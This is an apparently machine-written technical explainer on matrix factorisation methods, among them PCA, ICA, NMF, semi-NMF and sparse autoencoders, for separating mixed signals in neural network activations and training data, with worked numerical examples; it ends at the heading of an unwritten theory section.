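# Matrix factorisation for separating mixed signals in neural activations and training data

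## What it means to factorise mixed data

Matrix factorisation is a family of methods for writing a table of numbers as the product of two other tables. One lists a set of patterns, and the other lists how much of each pattern is in each row of the original. Environmental chemists use it to trace air pollution to its sources, and computer scientists use it to sort documents by topic. Neural network researchers apply it to the numbers inside a network and to the data used to train it, because both are mixtures. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a training set combines text from many sources.

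### Why one neuron responds to several things

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. A layer with 1,000 neurons therefore turns an input into a list of 1,000 activations, which is a vector, or a point in 1,000-dimensional space. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one such vector for every token.

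Many neurons in a layer respond to more than one subject. This limits the method used in early interpretability work, which examined a layer neuron by neuron, looking for one that is active only on the colour blue, for example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that fires for the name of a city in one context, and in others for a date, a piece of program code or a person's name. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition to the definition: the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour on both.

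The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons, so several things must share each neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red has the activations (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which form three arrows at equal angles in a plane. The first neuron is nonzero for all three colours, so it does not represent any single colour. If one measures the amount of red by projecting onto red's arrow, a red input gives 1, but a green or blue input gives −1/2 instead of 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this interference and explain that a nonlinear readout can suppress it when each thing is only rarely present. In the colour example, setting negative readings to zero is enough if only one colour is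 present at a time.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Two concepts can share two neurons even when there is room for each to have its own. If one has the pattern (1, 1) and the other (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the patterns are perfectly separable because they are at right angles. Shi and colleagues treat rotations of this kind as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons. Some of the measured overlap may also be an artefact of how researchers count. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that fire for both a financial bank and a river bank, and concluded that most of them encode the word form "bank" rather than two compressed concepts.

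### The mixing model

Factorisation relies on the assumption that a layer's vector is a sum of patterns, each scaled by some amount. These explanations share that assumption, so factorisation applies whichever of them is right.

Stack the vectors for many inputs on top of one another and the result is a data matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The mixing model is

$$X \approx CD, \qquad\text{or, entry by entry,}\qquad x_{ij} \approx \sum_{h=1}^{k} c_{ih}\,d_{hj}.$$

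Each row of $D$ is a component, a pattern over the columns that recurs across rows of the data. Each entry of $C$ is a coefficient, the amount of one component in one row of the data. So the activation of neuron $j$ on input $i$ is approximately a sum over components: the amount of component $h$ in the input, times the weight of neuron $j$ in component $h$. The analyst chooses $k$, the number of components, before fitting. The ≈ sign allows for noise and for anything in the data that is not additive. Papers also call the components factors, atoms, features or concepts, and many put the inputs in columns, which only transposes the matrices.

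The model is indifferent to what the numbers measure. Three kinds of table matter for neural networks and their data:

| Table | One row | One column | A component | A coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | an input or token | a neuron | a pattern of activity across neurons | how strongly the pattern is present in that input |
| Training gradients | a training example | a parameter, or a direction among parameters | a change to the parameters that several examples favour | how far that example pushes towards the change |
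| Word counts | a document | a word | a topic, as a weighted list of words | how much of the topic the document contains |

A training gradient is the direction in which a network's parameters would move to lower the loss (the error that training reduces) on one example. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) computed one for each of 5,000 instruction-response pairs, using a version of the language model Gemma with 2.2 million trainable parameters. This gives a table with 5,000 rows and 2.2 million columns, which Rosser compressed to 6,800 columns before factorising it into 500 components. The reason to factorise is that no single sum teaches a model arithmetic. Many arithmetic examples push the parameters in a similar direction, and a component should capture that shared direction.

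The additive form holds for word counts if the chance of a given word within a topic is the same in every document, as *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains. A document that is 70 per cent about court cases and 30 per cent about football then has word frequencies equal to 0.7 times those of the court topic plus 0.3 times those of the football topic.

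No such derivation shows that activations are sums of directions. That claim is the linear representation hypothesis, and the evidence on it is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite in its favour that adding a single direction to a model's activations can change behaviour in a targeted way. Against it, they cite representations that depend on nonlinear transformations or spread over several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a general law. Factorising activations relies on this hypothesis, so the results are subject to the same uncertainty however well the algorithm runs.

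### A small example

Take a layer of three neurons with two components, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A unit of the first component raises neuron 1 by 2 and neuron 3 by 1. A unit of the second raises neuron 2 by 3 and neuron 3 by 1. Neuron 3 is therefore the mixed one. Now let three inputs contain the components in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The last of them produces 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3), and the whole table is

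$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\\4&3&3\end{pmatrix}}_{X}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}}_{C}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}}_{D}.$$

The analyst has only $X$ and wants $C$ and $D$. Neuron 3 alone is little help because its readings are 1, 1 and 3, so the first two inputs look identical although they have nothing in common. Across all the neurons, though, the third row equals twice the first plus the second, so two components are enough to produce the whole table.

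It does not follow that the two components are the right ones. The pair (2, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 2) reproduces $X$ just as exactly, with the amounts (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). On this reading the second input contains minus one unit of the first component. An analyst who rules out negative amounts can reject it; one who only wants a small error has no reason to. Rivals of this sort exist for any table until the analyst adds assumptions, and the theory of identifiability studies which assumptions leave a single answer. (A change of scale, such as doubling a component and halving its amounts, always remains possible and does no harm.)

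The example is also easier than it looks because the first two inputs each contain only one component, so the first two rows show the components directly. If the amounts had been (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the rows would have been (2, 3, 2), (4, 3, 3) and (2, 6, 3), and neither component would appear on its own in the table.

### Known and unknown sources

The problem is much simpler if the analyst already knows the components. For example, the components might be (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and the row to be explained (4, 3, 3). Each unit of the first component adds 2 to neuron 1's reading and the second component adds nothing, so a reading of 4 means two units of the first. Neuron 2 responds only to the second component, which adds 3 per unit, so a reading of 3 means one unit. Each unit of either component adds 1 to neuron 3's reading, which matches these amounts because 2 + 1 = 3. With noisy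 data the three readings will not agree perfectly, so the analyst chooses the amounts that minimise the squared mismatch. This is estimation of proportions from known sources. When neither the components nor the amounts are known, the problem is blind separation.

Air pollution researchers have long worked with both known and unknown sources. Hopke (2021), in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, starts with the case where investigators have already identified the sources of airborne particles and measured their chemical make-up, so they only need to estimate how much each source contributed to each sample. In many places nobody has done this, and investigators must estimate the number of sources, their composition and their contributions from the samples alone. Hopke's example is a set of air samples taken near a steel mill and a road where cars burn leaded petrol, and measured for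 lead, bromine and chromium. Lead and bromine rise and fall together because exhaust contains both, while chromium from the mill varies independently. The analysis should find two sources in the three columns of measurements, along with the ratio of lead to bromine in exhaust.

The problem takes both forms for training data too. Someone with samples of encyclopaedia text, program code and forum posts may want to find only the data mixture, which is the proportions in which a training set combines them. Someone who does not know what kinds of text went in has to find the kinds as well as their proportions.

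For activations, the counterpart of a known source is a concept for which researchers have labelled examples, so they can fit a direction to the labels. Barez and colleagues report that such supervised methods often beat sparse autoencoders, a widely used blind method, at detecting a concept and steering a model with it. The main argument for taking on the harder, blind problem is that researchers cannot label a concept they have not thought of.

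### From minerals and smoke to faces

The non-negative version of the model is older than its name. Brie, Gillis and Moussaoui, in *Non-negative matrix factorization*, trace it to an analysis of mineral data in the 1960s, and mathematicians later studied when such factorisations exist. The modern form came from environmental chemistry. Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, wrote the data as $X = GF + E$, where $G$ and $F$ play the parts of $C$ and $D$, no entry of either may be negative, and $E$ holds the residuals. They chose the two factors to minimise

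$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{e_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the known uncertainty of each measurement. An imprecise reading thus counts for less than a precise one, which is important for environmental data because their precision varies so widely. The alternative at the time was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds components at right angles to one another in order of the variation they explain, followed by a rotation to make them more plausible. Paatero and Tapper found that their method usually fitted better, and that often no rotation could clear the older solutions of negative entries. In this field a negative entry is a physical absurdity. As Hopke puts the constraints, a source cannot contain a negative percentage of an element, nor can it emit negative mass.

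In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung brought the idea to a much wider audience, under the name non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), with a paper in *Nature* on pictures of faces. They represented each picture as a list of pixel values, and the resulting components looked like parts of a face, such as noses, eyes and ears. Fu and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on 13,232 photographs of 101 × 101 pixels, with 49 components, and also obtained recognisable parts. The intuition is that components can only add brightness. If one component puts brightness where a face has none, no other component can subtract it, which favours components that cover small regions. Lee and Seung also supplied simple update rules, which made the method easy to run. Donoho and Stodden soon asked under what conditions the parts NMF finds are the true ones.

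Factorisation methods used for physical data and images need adapting for neural networks. Because activations can be negative, Barez and colleagues find that most work on networks uses semi-NMF, a relaxed variant of NMF that allows negative components but not negative coefficients. Another method is sparse dictionary learning, in which each row may use only a few components. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, neuroscientists first used it to model biological neurons as the hidden factors behind natural images. In interpretability, the neurons are instead the data, and researchers hope to infer the hidden factors behind them.

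### Three claims about a component

With the faces, the components only had to rebuild the pictures and include parts people recognised, such as a nose. A neural network computes with its activations, so researchers can also ask whether a component contributes to that computation. They may claim that their components reconstruct the data, that people can name them, or that the model uses them. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

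Reconstruction is measured by the squared error. In the small example, the squared entries of $X$ sum to 49. Dropping the second component without changing the other amounts leaves squared errors that sum to 20, so the first component accounts for about 59 per cent of the total. Both components together reconstruct the table exactly. The rival pair with the negative amount does too, so a perfect score cannot show that an analyst has found the components that produced the data.

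To name a component, researchers usually look at the inputs with the largest coefficients and describe what they share. They can test the description by checking how well it predicts the coefficients on other inputs. But Shi and colleagues point out that the network may not use a feature that is easy to describe. They grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims at the upper end require an intervention, in which researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues go further by including causal relevance in the definition of a feature.

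A component could pass every test but this one. Suppose that the next layer of the three-neuron network takes input only from neuron 2. Neuron 2's values for the three inputs are 0, 3 and 3, which is three times the amount of the second component in each. The first component could be part of an exact reconstruction and have an obvious name (every input that contains it might mention dogs), but removing it would change nothing downstream.

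Measurements on a real model can disagree in a similar way. Rosser scored each gradient component for coherence, the average similarity between the gradients of the examples that use it most. The five most coherent components all matched recognisable types of task, such as short factual questions and simple arithmetic. Rosser then tested five components from across the range of scores by adding them to the model's weights or subtracting them. A component for yes/no classification, with a coherence of 0.647, raised the share of yes/no answers from 39 to at most 51 per cent, though applying it in the opposite direction could remove them altogether. A component for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.103 but raised the share of answers with bullets from 33 to 94 per cent.

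## How the main methods compute their components

The methods that researchers apply to activations, gradients and word counts all fit the model $X \approx CD$. Most of them judge the fit by the squared error

$$\|X-CD\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\bigl(x_{ij}-(CD)_{ij}\bigr)^2 .$$

If $X$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, then $C$ has $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and $D$ has $k$ rows and $m$ columns. Different pairs of tables can fit $X$ equally well because, as Fu and colleagues explain, $CQ$ and $Q^{-1}D$ have the same product as $C$ and $D$ for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $Q$. The alternative pair in the three-neuron example came from one such $Q$. Each method therefore adds a constraint, which largely determines what its components look like.

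### PCA and the SVD

The singular value decomposition (SVD) requires its components to be at right angles to one another. The first component is the direction that gives the largest sum of squared lengths when the rows of $X$ are projected onto it. Each later component gives the largest such sum among directions at right angles to all earlier ones. PCA does the same after subtracting each column's mean, so its components follow the variation around the average input.

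The components can be calculated directly. They are the $k$ eigenvectors of the $m \times m$ matrix $X^{\mathsf T}X$ (the directions that the matrix stretches without turning) with the largest eigenvalues, in descending order. Each coefficient is the projection of a row of $X$ onto a component, so $C = XD^{\mathsf T}$. Textbooks write the result as $X = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$. In that notation, the rows of $D$ are the first $k$ columns of $V$, and $C$ is the first $k$ columns of $U\Sigma$.

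For the three-row example,

$$X^{\mathsf T}X=\begin{pmatrix}20&12&14\\12&18&12\\14&12&11\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 42, 7 and 0. The first two eigenvectors are (10, 9, 8) and (10, −12, 1), before scaling to length one. The eigenvalues add up to 49, the sum of the squared entries of $X$, so one component leaves an error of 7 and two leave none. No other method can get below 7 with one component, because the SVD gives the smallest squared error possible for every $k$.

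Neither vector is one of the components that produced the data. Those were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), which are not at right angles, so the SVD could not have returned both. It builds the first row like this instead:

$$(2,0,1)=\tfrac{4}{35}(10,9,8)+\tfrac{3}{35}(10,-12,1).$$

Neuron 2 is inactive on this input, but one component adds 36/35 to its activation and the other subtracts 36/35. PCA does not limit this cancellation. Centring the data makes each component's coefficients average zero, so some of them must be negative.

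Barez and colleagues describe PCA as fast, stable and scalable, but doubt that its orthogonality constraint suits neural networks, where the underlying features often correlate or overlap. They also note that much of what interests researchers appears only in particular contexts. A pattern that is strong on one token in ten thousand adds little to the total variance, so PCA ranks it low.

### ICA

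Independent component analysis (ICA) gives up the right angles. It looks for coefficients that are statistically independent, so that the amount of one component in an input is no guide to the amounts of the others. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, build on the usual algorithm, FastICA, which works in three steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean, which gives $X_c$.
2. Whiten it, by multiplying by a matrix $K$ chosen so that the columns of $Z = X_cK^{\mathsf T}$ are uncorrelated and have variance one. PCA does this if one divides each coefficient by its standard deviation.
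3. Find the rotation $W$ for which the coefficients $C = ZW^{\mathsf T}$ are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve.

After whitening, the columns stay uncorrelated with variance one however the data is rotated, so ICA uses the shape of the distribution, rather than correlations, to choose a rotation. Suppose that two coefficients are each +1 or −1, decided by separate coin flips. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces one of them with their sum divided by √2, which is −1.41, 0 or 1.41 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. This distribution looks more like a Gaussian bell curve than that of either original coefficient. Adding independent quantities generally has this effect, so ICA rotates the axes until the coefficients look least Gaussian.

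To measure the distance from a Gaussian, FastICA averages a function $G$ over the coefficients, commonly $G(c)=\log\cosh c$, and compares the result with the average for a standard Gaussian variable $\nu$:

$$\max_{WW^{\mathsf T}=I}\;\sum_{h=1}^{k}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i}G(c_{ih})-\mathbb E\,G(\nu)\Bigr)^2 .$$

FastICA starts from a random rotation matrix $W$. In each round it replaces every row $w$ of $W$ with the average of $z_i\tanh(w\cdot z_i)$ over the whitened data points $z_i$, minus $w$ times the average of $1-\tanh^2(w\cdot z_i)$, and then makes the rows orthonormal again. It stops when the rows no longer change direction. If the true coefficients are Gaussian, all rotations score the same, so the method cannot recover the true components.

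The components are at right angles only in the whitened space, so in the original space the direction used to measure a component differs from the pattern it adds. Liu and Han call the measuring directions the reading map and the added patterns the writing map. The reading map is $R=WK$, so $C=X_cR^{\mathsf T}$, and the rows of $D$ are the columns of the pseudo-inverse of $R$ (its ordinary inverse when $k=m$). In PCA the two directions are the same. ICA coefficients can be negative, as in PCA, and classical ICA cannot return more components than there are columns.

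Liu and Han found that FastICA often failed to converge on language models, because a few tokens have very large activations and a few components keep oscillating. With a million activations from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, it met the standard stopping rule on only 2 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length one raised this to 8. When they also accepted a fit once 95 per cent of its components had settled, the number rose to 10, with 21.5 per cent fewer iterations than the standard version. If a layer still fails, their program halves the number of components, $k$, and tries again, so $k$ can depend on whether the algorithm converges as well as on the analyst's choice.

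### NMF

NMF minimises the squared error over non-negative $C$ and $D$. No formula gives the answer, and *Fast Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Coordinate and Block Coordinate Updates* (2019) notes that exact solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every table. Finding the best $C$ or $D$ with the other fixed is easy, though, because it is a convex least-squares problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. Gillis and Glineur (2011) explain in *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that most algorithms alternate between updating $C$ and updating $D$, and that the rule for one also works for the other after transposing $X$.

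The best-known rules are the multiplicative updates that Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed:

$$D\leftarrow D\circ\frac{C^{\mathsf T}X}{C^{\mathsf T}CD},\qquad C\leftarrow C\circ\frac{XD^{\mathsf T}}{CDD^{\mathsf T}} .$$

The circle and the fraction bar mean entry-by-entry multiplication and division. In the rule for $D$, the numerator adds up a neuron's actual readings, weighted by how much of the component each input contains. The denominator is the same weighted sum of the readings predicted by the current $CD$. An entry grows when the prediction is too low, because the ratio is then above one, and shrinks when the prediction is too high.

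These rules are a form of gradient descent. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to $D$ is $C^{\mathsf T}CD-C^{\mathsf T}X$, and an ordinary step subtracts a multiple of this gradient, which can push an entry below zero. If each entry has its own step size, $D/(C^{\mathsf T}CD)$, the old value cancels and the step becomes the multiplicative rule. This rule only multiplies and divides non-negative numbers, so an entry that starts non-negative stays non-negative.

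Lee and Seung also proved that the updates never increase the error. Their proof constructs, at each step, a simpler function that equals the error at the current point and is at least as large everywhere else. Minimising this function therefore cannot increase the true error. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a supplementary guide to the proofs.

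One round on the three-row example shows the rules at work. Start with

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry of $CD$ is 3, and the squared error is 28. The update of $D$ needs

$$C^{\mathsf T}X=\begin{pmatrix}12&9&9\\6&9&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{\mathsf T}CD=\begin{pmatrix}15&15&15\\12&12&12\end{pmatrix},$$

and dividing one by the other gives

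$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6&0.6\\0.5&0.75&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The error falls to 15.1. The update of $C$ uses this new $D$:

$$XD^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}2.2&1.5\\2.4&2.75\\6.8&5.75\end{pmatrix},\quad CDD^{\mathsf T}\approx\begin{pmatrix}3.87&3.36\\3.66&3.28\\3.87&3.36\end{pmatrix},\quad C\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.14&0.45\\0.66&1.68\\3.51&1.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

The error is now 5.8, which is below 7, the lowest error a single component could reach. The first component has begun to put more weight on neuron 1 and the second on neuron 2, as they should. The entry for neuron 2 is zero in the true first component. The algorithm can approach zero but never reach it, because it only multiplies a positive number by positive ratios.

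That zero follows from the non-negativity constraint. Neuron 2 is silent on the first input and no negative contribution can cancel a positive one, so in an exact fit any component present in that input must have a zero for neuron 2. This restricts NMF much more when the data contain many zeros than when they contain none. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) point out in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* that NMF components are not always sparse or part-like, despite the early results on faces.

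Lee and Seung also give updates for a different measure of misfit, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the entries of $X$ and $CD$ as if they were probabilities or counts. Ding and colleagues note that, for word counts, this version is equivalent to an older topic model, probabilistic latent semantic analysis.

### Semi-NMF

One way to apply NMF to activations is to add a constant to every entry in the table, which removes the negative numbers but changes the problem. When Ding and colleagues tried this on a benchmark of 5,000 waveforms, the share that the factorisation grouped correctly fell from 59 to 50 per cent.

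Semi-NMF, their alternative, constrains only the coefficients, so the best components for a given $C$ come from ordinary least squares:

$$D\leftarrow(C^{\mathsf T}C)^{-1}C^{\mathsf T}X .$$

The coefficients still need a multiplicative step, but $XD^{\mathsf T}$ and $DD^{\mathsf T}$ can now have negative entries. The algorithm splits each into a positive part $A^+=(|A|+A)/2$ and a negative part $A^-=(|A|-A)/2$, so that $A=A^+-A^-$, and updates

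$$C\leftarrow C\circ\sqrt{\frac{(XD^{\mathsf T})^{+}+C\,(DD^{\mathsf T})^{-}}{(XD^{\mathsf T})^{-}+C\,(DD^{\mathsf T})^{+}}}\;.$$

The numerator and denominator are both non-negative, so $C$ stays non-negative. Once the updates settle, each coefficient is either zero or at a value where a small change would not reduce the error.

Ding and colleagues developed this model from k-means clustering, which assigns every row to one of $k$ groups and represents it by the group's average. When k-means is written as $CD$, each row of $C$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and $D$ holds the averages. Semi-NMF allows a row to belong to several groups in any non-negative amounts. Its algorithm starts from the k-means solution with 0.2 added to every entry of $C$, because a multiplicative rule cannot change a zero.

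Semi-NMF's requirement that coefficients be non-negative is a weak constraint. On a small table of seven data points with five measurements each, semi-NMF with two components had a residual of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the SVD. An extra component can remove the effect of the constraint entirely. If an exact factorisation has negative coefficients, one can add a component equal to minus the sum of the others. The components then sum to zero, so raising all the coefficients of a row by the same amount leaves the row unchanged, and they can be raised until none is negative. Semi-NMF doesn't allow a component to be subtracted, but components can still cancel each other through their negative entries.

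The constraint also doesn't keep the number of components in each input small. On seven datasets, Ding and colleagues found that between 82 and 99.9 per cent of semi-NMF coefficients were above a threshold close to zero. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to language models, with $k$ between 100 and 400, and adds a sparsity step. This step keeps a fixed percentage of the entries in each component, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. It limits the number of neurons in each component, but an input may still contain many components.

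### Sparse dictionary learning

The methods described so far normally use no more components than there are columns, which is too few if activations are in superposition. Sparse dictionary learning allows more components than columns ($k > m$) but limits how many components each row may use.

The example of three colours in two neurons shows why the limit is necessary. The three arrows add up to zero, so the vector for a pure red input can be written in more than one way. It can be one unit of red, 1.5 units of red plus half a unit each of green and blue, or minus one unit of green and minus one of blue. All three combinations give exactly the same vector, but only the first uses a single colour.

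Counting the non-zero coefficients would pick it out, but a count changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The usual penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, known as the L1 norm:

$$\min_{C,D}\;\sum_i\Bigl(\|x_i-c_iD\|^2+\lambda\sum_h|c_{ih}|\Bigr),\qquad\|d_h\|=1 .$$

Here $x_i$ and $c_i$ are the $i$th rows of $X$ and $C$, $d_h$ is the $h$th component, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the red input, the three solutions have penalties of $\lambda$, $2.5\lambda$ and $2\lambda$, so the optimiser chooses the pure one. Each component must have length one because otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the optimiser could lower the penalty by halving all the coefficients and doubling the components, without making the coefficients any sparser.

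The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose an input contains only an amount $a$ of one component. Minimising $(a-c)^2+\lambda c$ gives $c=a-\lambda/2$, so the estimate is always too small. With $\lambda=0.2$, a true amount of 1 comes out as 0.9.

Classical algorithms for sparse dictionary learning alternate between two steps, as NMF does. They hold the components fixed while finding a sparse set of coefficients for each row separately, then hold those coefficients fixed while improving the components. K-SVD, a standard example, improves one component at a time. It takes the rows that use the component, subtracts everything the other components explain, and replaces the component with the leading SVD direction of what remains.

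### Sparse autoencoders

A language model produces activations for billions of tokens, and Barez and colleagues observe that solving a new problem for each of them is impractical. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that calculation with a formula. Its encoder computes the coefficients in one step,

$$c_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_iW+b),\qquad \hat x_i=c_iD,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ together by gradient descent on batches of activations, usually with the same objective as above. The model is still $X\approx CD$. In this form it has non-negative coefficients and components of either sign, like semi-NMF, along with a sparsity penalty and usually far more components.

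The drawback is that the method can only produce coefficients that this formula can compute. For the colours, let the columns of $W$ be the three arrows and let $b$ be zero. The formula is then correct for a single colour, but an input with one unit each of red and green gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), half the true amounts. No other weights give the right amounts for every combination, because the coefficient for red would have to be 1 for red alone, for red with green and for red with blue. These three points do not lie on a line, and a linear formula that equals 1 at all three equals 1 everywhere, even for green alone, where it should be 0. A row-by-row method restricted to non-negative coefficients can find the right amounts for all of these inputs, apart from shrinkage.

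Researchers have changed the encoder mainly to avoid shrinkage. Top-k SAEs keep only the k largest readings for each input and need no penalty on their size. (Here k is the number of active components, commonly between 32 and 150, not the total.) Batch Top-k SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more components than a simple one. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each component and pass on readings above it unchanged. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a component is present and how much of it there is. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU has the strongest reported reconstruction for a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, and better reconstruction does not reliably improve results in later use.

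### Starting points and local minima

PCA gives the same components every time, except that their signs are arbitrary and components with equal variance can be rotated among themselves. The other methods improve a starting guess step by step and can give different components on different runs.

The three-row example shows that the factorisation problem is not convex. The example's true factorisation has zero error, and so does the version with the two components swapped. In a convex problem, the average of these two solutions would also have zero error, but here it gives two identical components, (1, 1.5, 1), and a squared error of 9.75. Larger problems can also have local minima with more error than the best solution, so Ding and colleagues guarantee only that their updates reach a local minimum.

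If the two components start out identical, with identical coefficients, every NMF update changes them in the same way, so they stay identical and the error can never fall below 7. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, list other weaknesses of the multiplicative update in semi-NMF: an entry that becomes zero stays at zero, and the denominator can become zero. They prefer coordinate descent, which solves for a small block of entries at a time while holding the rest fixed. Each round takes almost the same amount of computation, and the method converges much faster.

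*Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Langville, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the starting point affects the speed and accuracy of many NMF algorithms, especially those that alternate least-squares steps. Common starting points are random numbers, a k-means solution or an SVD with its negative entries removed. A simple precaution is to run the method from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest error. Sensitivity to the starting point varies with the data. Ding and colleagues, for example, got very similar NMF solutions from different random starts.

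A bad start can also leave SAE components unused. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary may be such "dead" features in a poorly tuned SAE. A component may start where there are few activations, or a strong penalty may suppress it before it becomes useful. Remedies include restarting dead components from inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and raising the penalty gradually.

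### Choosing the number of components

With PCA, the analyst can choose $k$ later, because the first ten components are the same whether the analyst computes ten or a hundred. With NMF and the other iterative methods, the analyst generally has to refit the whole model when $k$ changes, and a component found with $k=10$ may have no exact counterpart at $k=11$.

The error alone cannot determine the number of components $k$, because the best achievable error never rises as $k$ grows. *New SVD based initialization strategy for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2014) proposes taking enough components to cover 90 per cent of the sum of the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $X^{\mathsf T}X$. In the three-row example, the singular values are 6.48 and 2.65. The first makes up only 71 per cent of the total, so the rule gives $k=2$. The 90 per cent threshold is a convention,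 and with noisy data it can easily include components that describe only noise.

Cross-validation is a more direct test. The analyst hides some entries of $X$, fits the model to the rest and checks how well $CD$ predicts the hidden entries. When $k$ is too large, the model fits noise and its predictions get worse. Another approach is to choose the $k$ that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the factors and the remaining errors. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) chooses $k$ based on how sensitive the residual is to the starting point.

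For activations, there may be no single correct number of components. Barez and colleagues describe how a component in a small SAE can split into several as the dictionary grows. A component that responds to "bank" in both senses may split usefully into an investment-bank component and a river-bank component, or it may become a set of components that respond to the word in any context. The analyst has to choose a level of detail as well as a dictionary size, and in an SAE the strength of the sparsity constraint also affects that level.

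### Cost

Most of the computation in an NMF update goes into the products $C^{\mathsf T}X$ and $XD^{\mathsf T}$, which take $nmk$ multiplications each. The smaller products add a number proportional to $(n+m)k^2$. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the computation when $k$ is small compared with the dimensions of the table, and more than doubles it when $k$ is larger. When Fu and colleagues factorised their photographs of faces, each of the large products took about 6.6 billion multiplications, and they ran 5,000 rounds. Ding and colleagues estimate about 100 rounds for their own algorithms.

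PCA computes $X^{\mathsf T}X$ once, using about $nm^2$ multiplications, and then finds the eigenvectors of that $m \times m$ matrix. Each FastICA iteration uses a number of multiplications proportional to $nk^2$, because each of the $k$ components has $k$ entries in the whitened space.

An SAE uses $mk$ multiplications to encode an activation and, without shortcuts for zeros, another $mk$ to decode it. This number grows linearly with $k$, but $k$ is large. Reported dictionaries for one layer commonly have 2 to 16 times as many components as columns. At 16 times, a single pass through the data takes $32nm^2$ multiplications, not counting gradient computation. Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, a public collection, has hundreds of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with tens of millions of components in total, and that the project used over 20 per cent of the computing power that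 went into training GPT-3. Once trained, an SAE decomposes a new activation almost immediately, while K-SVD has to solve another optimisation problem.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Components ($D$) | Coefficients ($C$) | Number of components | Assumption about the data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and SVD | At right angles, length one | Either sign | At most the smaller of $n$ and $m$ | Important patterns are orthogonal and explain much of the variation | Eigenvectors, with no starting guess |
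| ICA | Either sign, any angle | Either sign, as independent as possible | At most $m$ in the classical form | Amounts of different components are independent and not Gaussian | Centre, whiten, rotate |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | Usually below $n$ and $m$ | Parts add and never cancel | Multiplicative updates or coordinate descent |
| Semi-NMF | Either sign | Non-negative | Usually below $n$ and $m$ | Patterns are present in positive amounts or absent | Least squares for $D$, multiplicative step for $C$ |
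| Sparse dictionary learning | Either sign, length one | Few non-zero entries per row | Can exceed $m$ | Each input contains few of the patterns | Alternate between sparse coefficients and better components |
| Sparse autoencoder | Either sign, usually length one | Non-negative, few non-zero entries per row | Usually exceeds $m$ | Each input contains few of the patterns, and a simple encoder can detect them | Gradient descent on encoder and components together |

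## Theory: when the data determine the components

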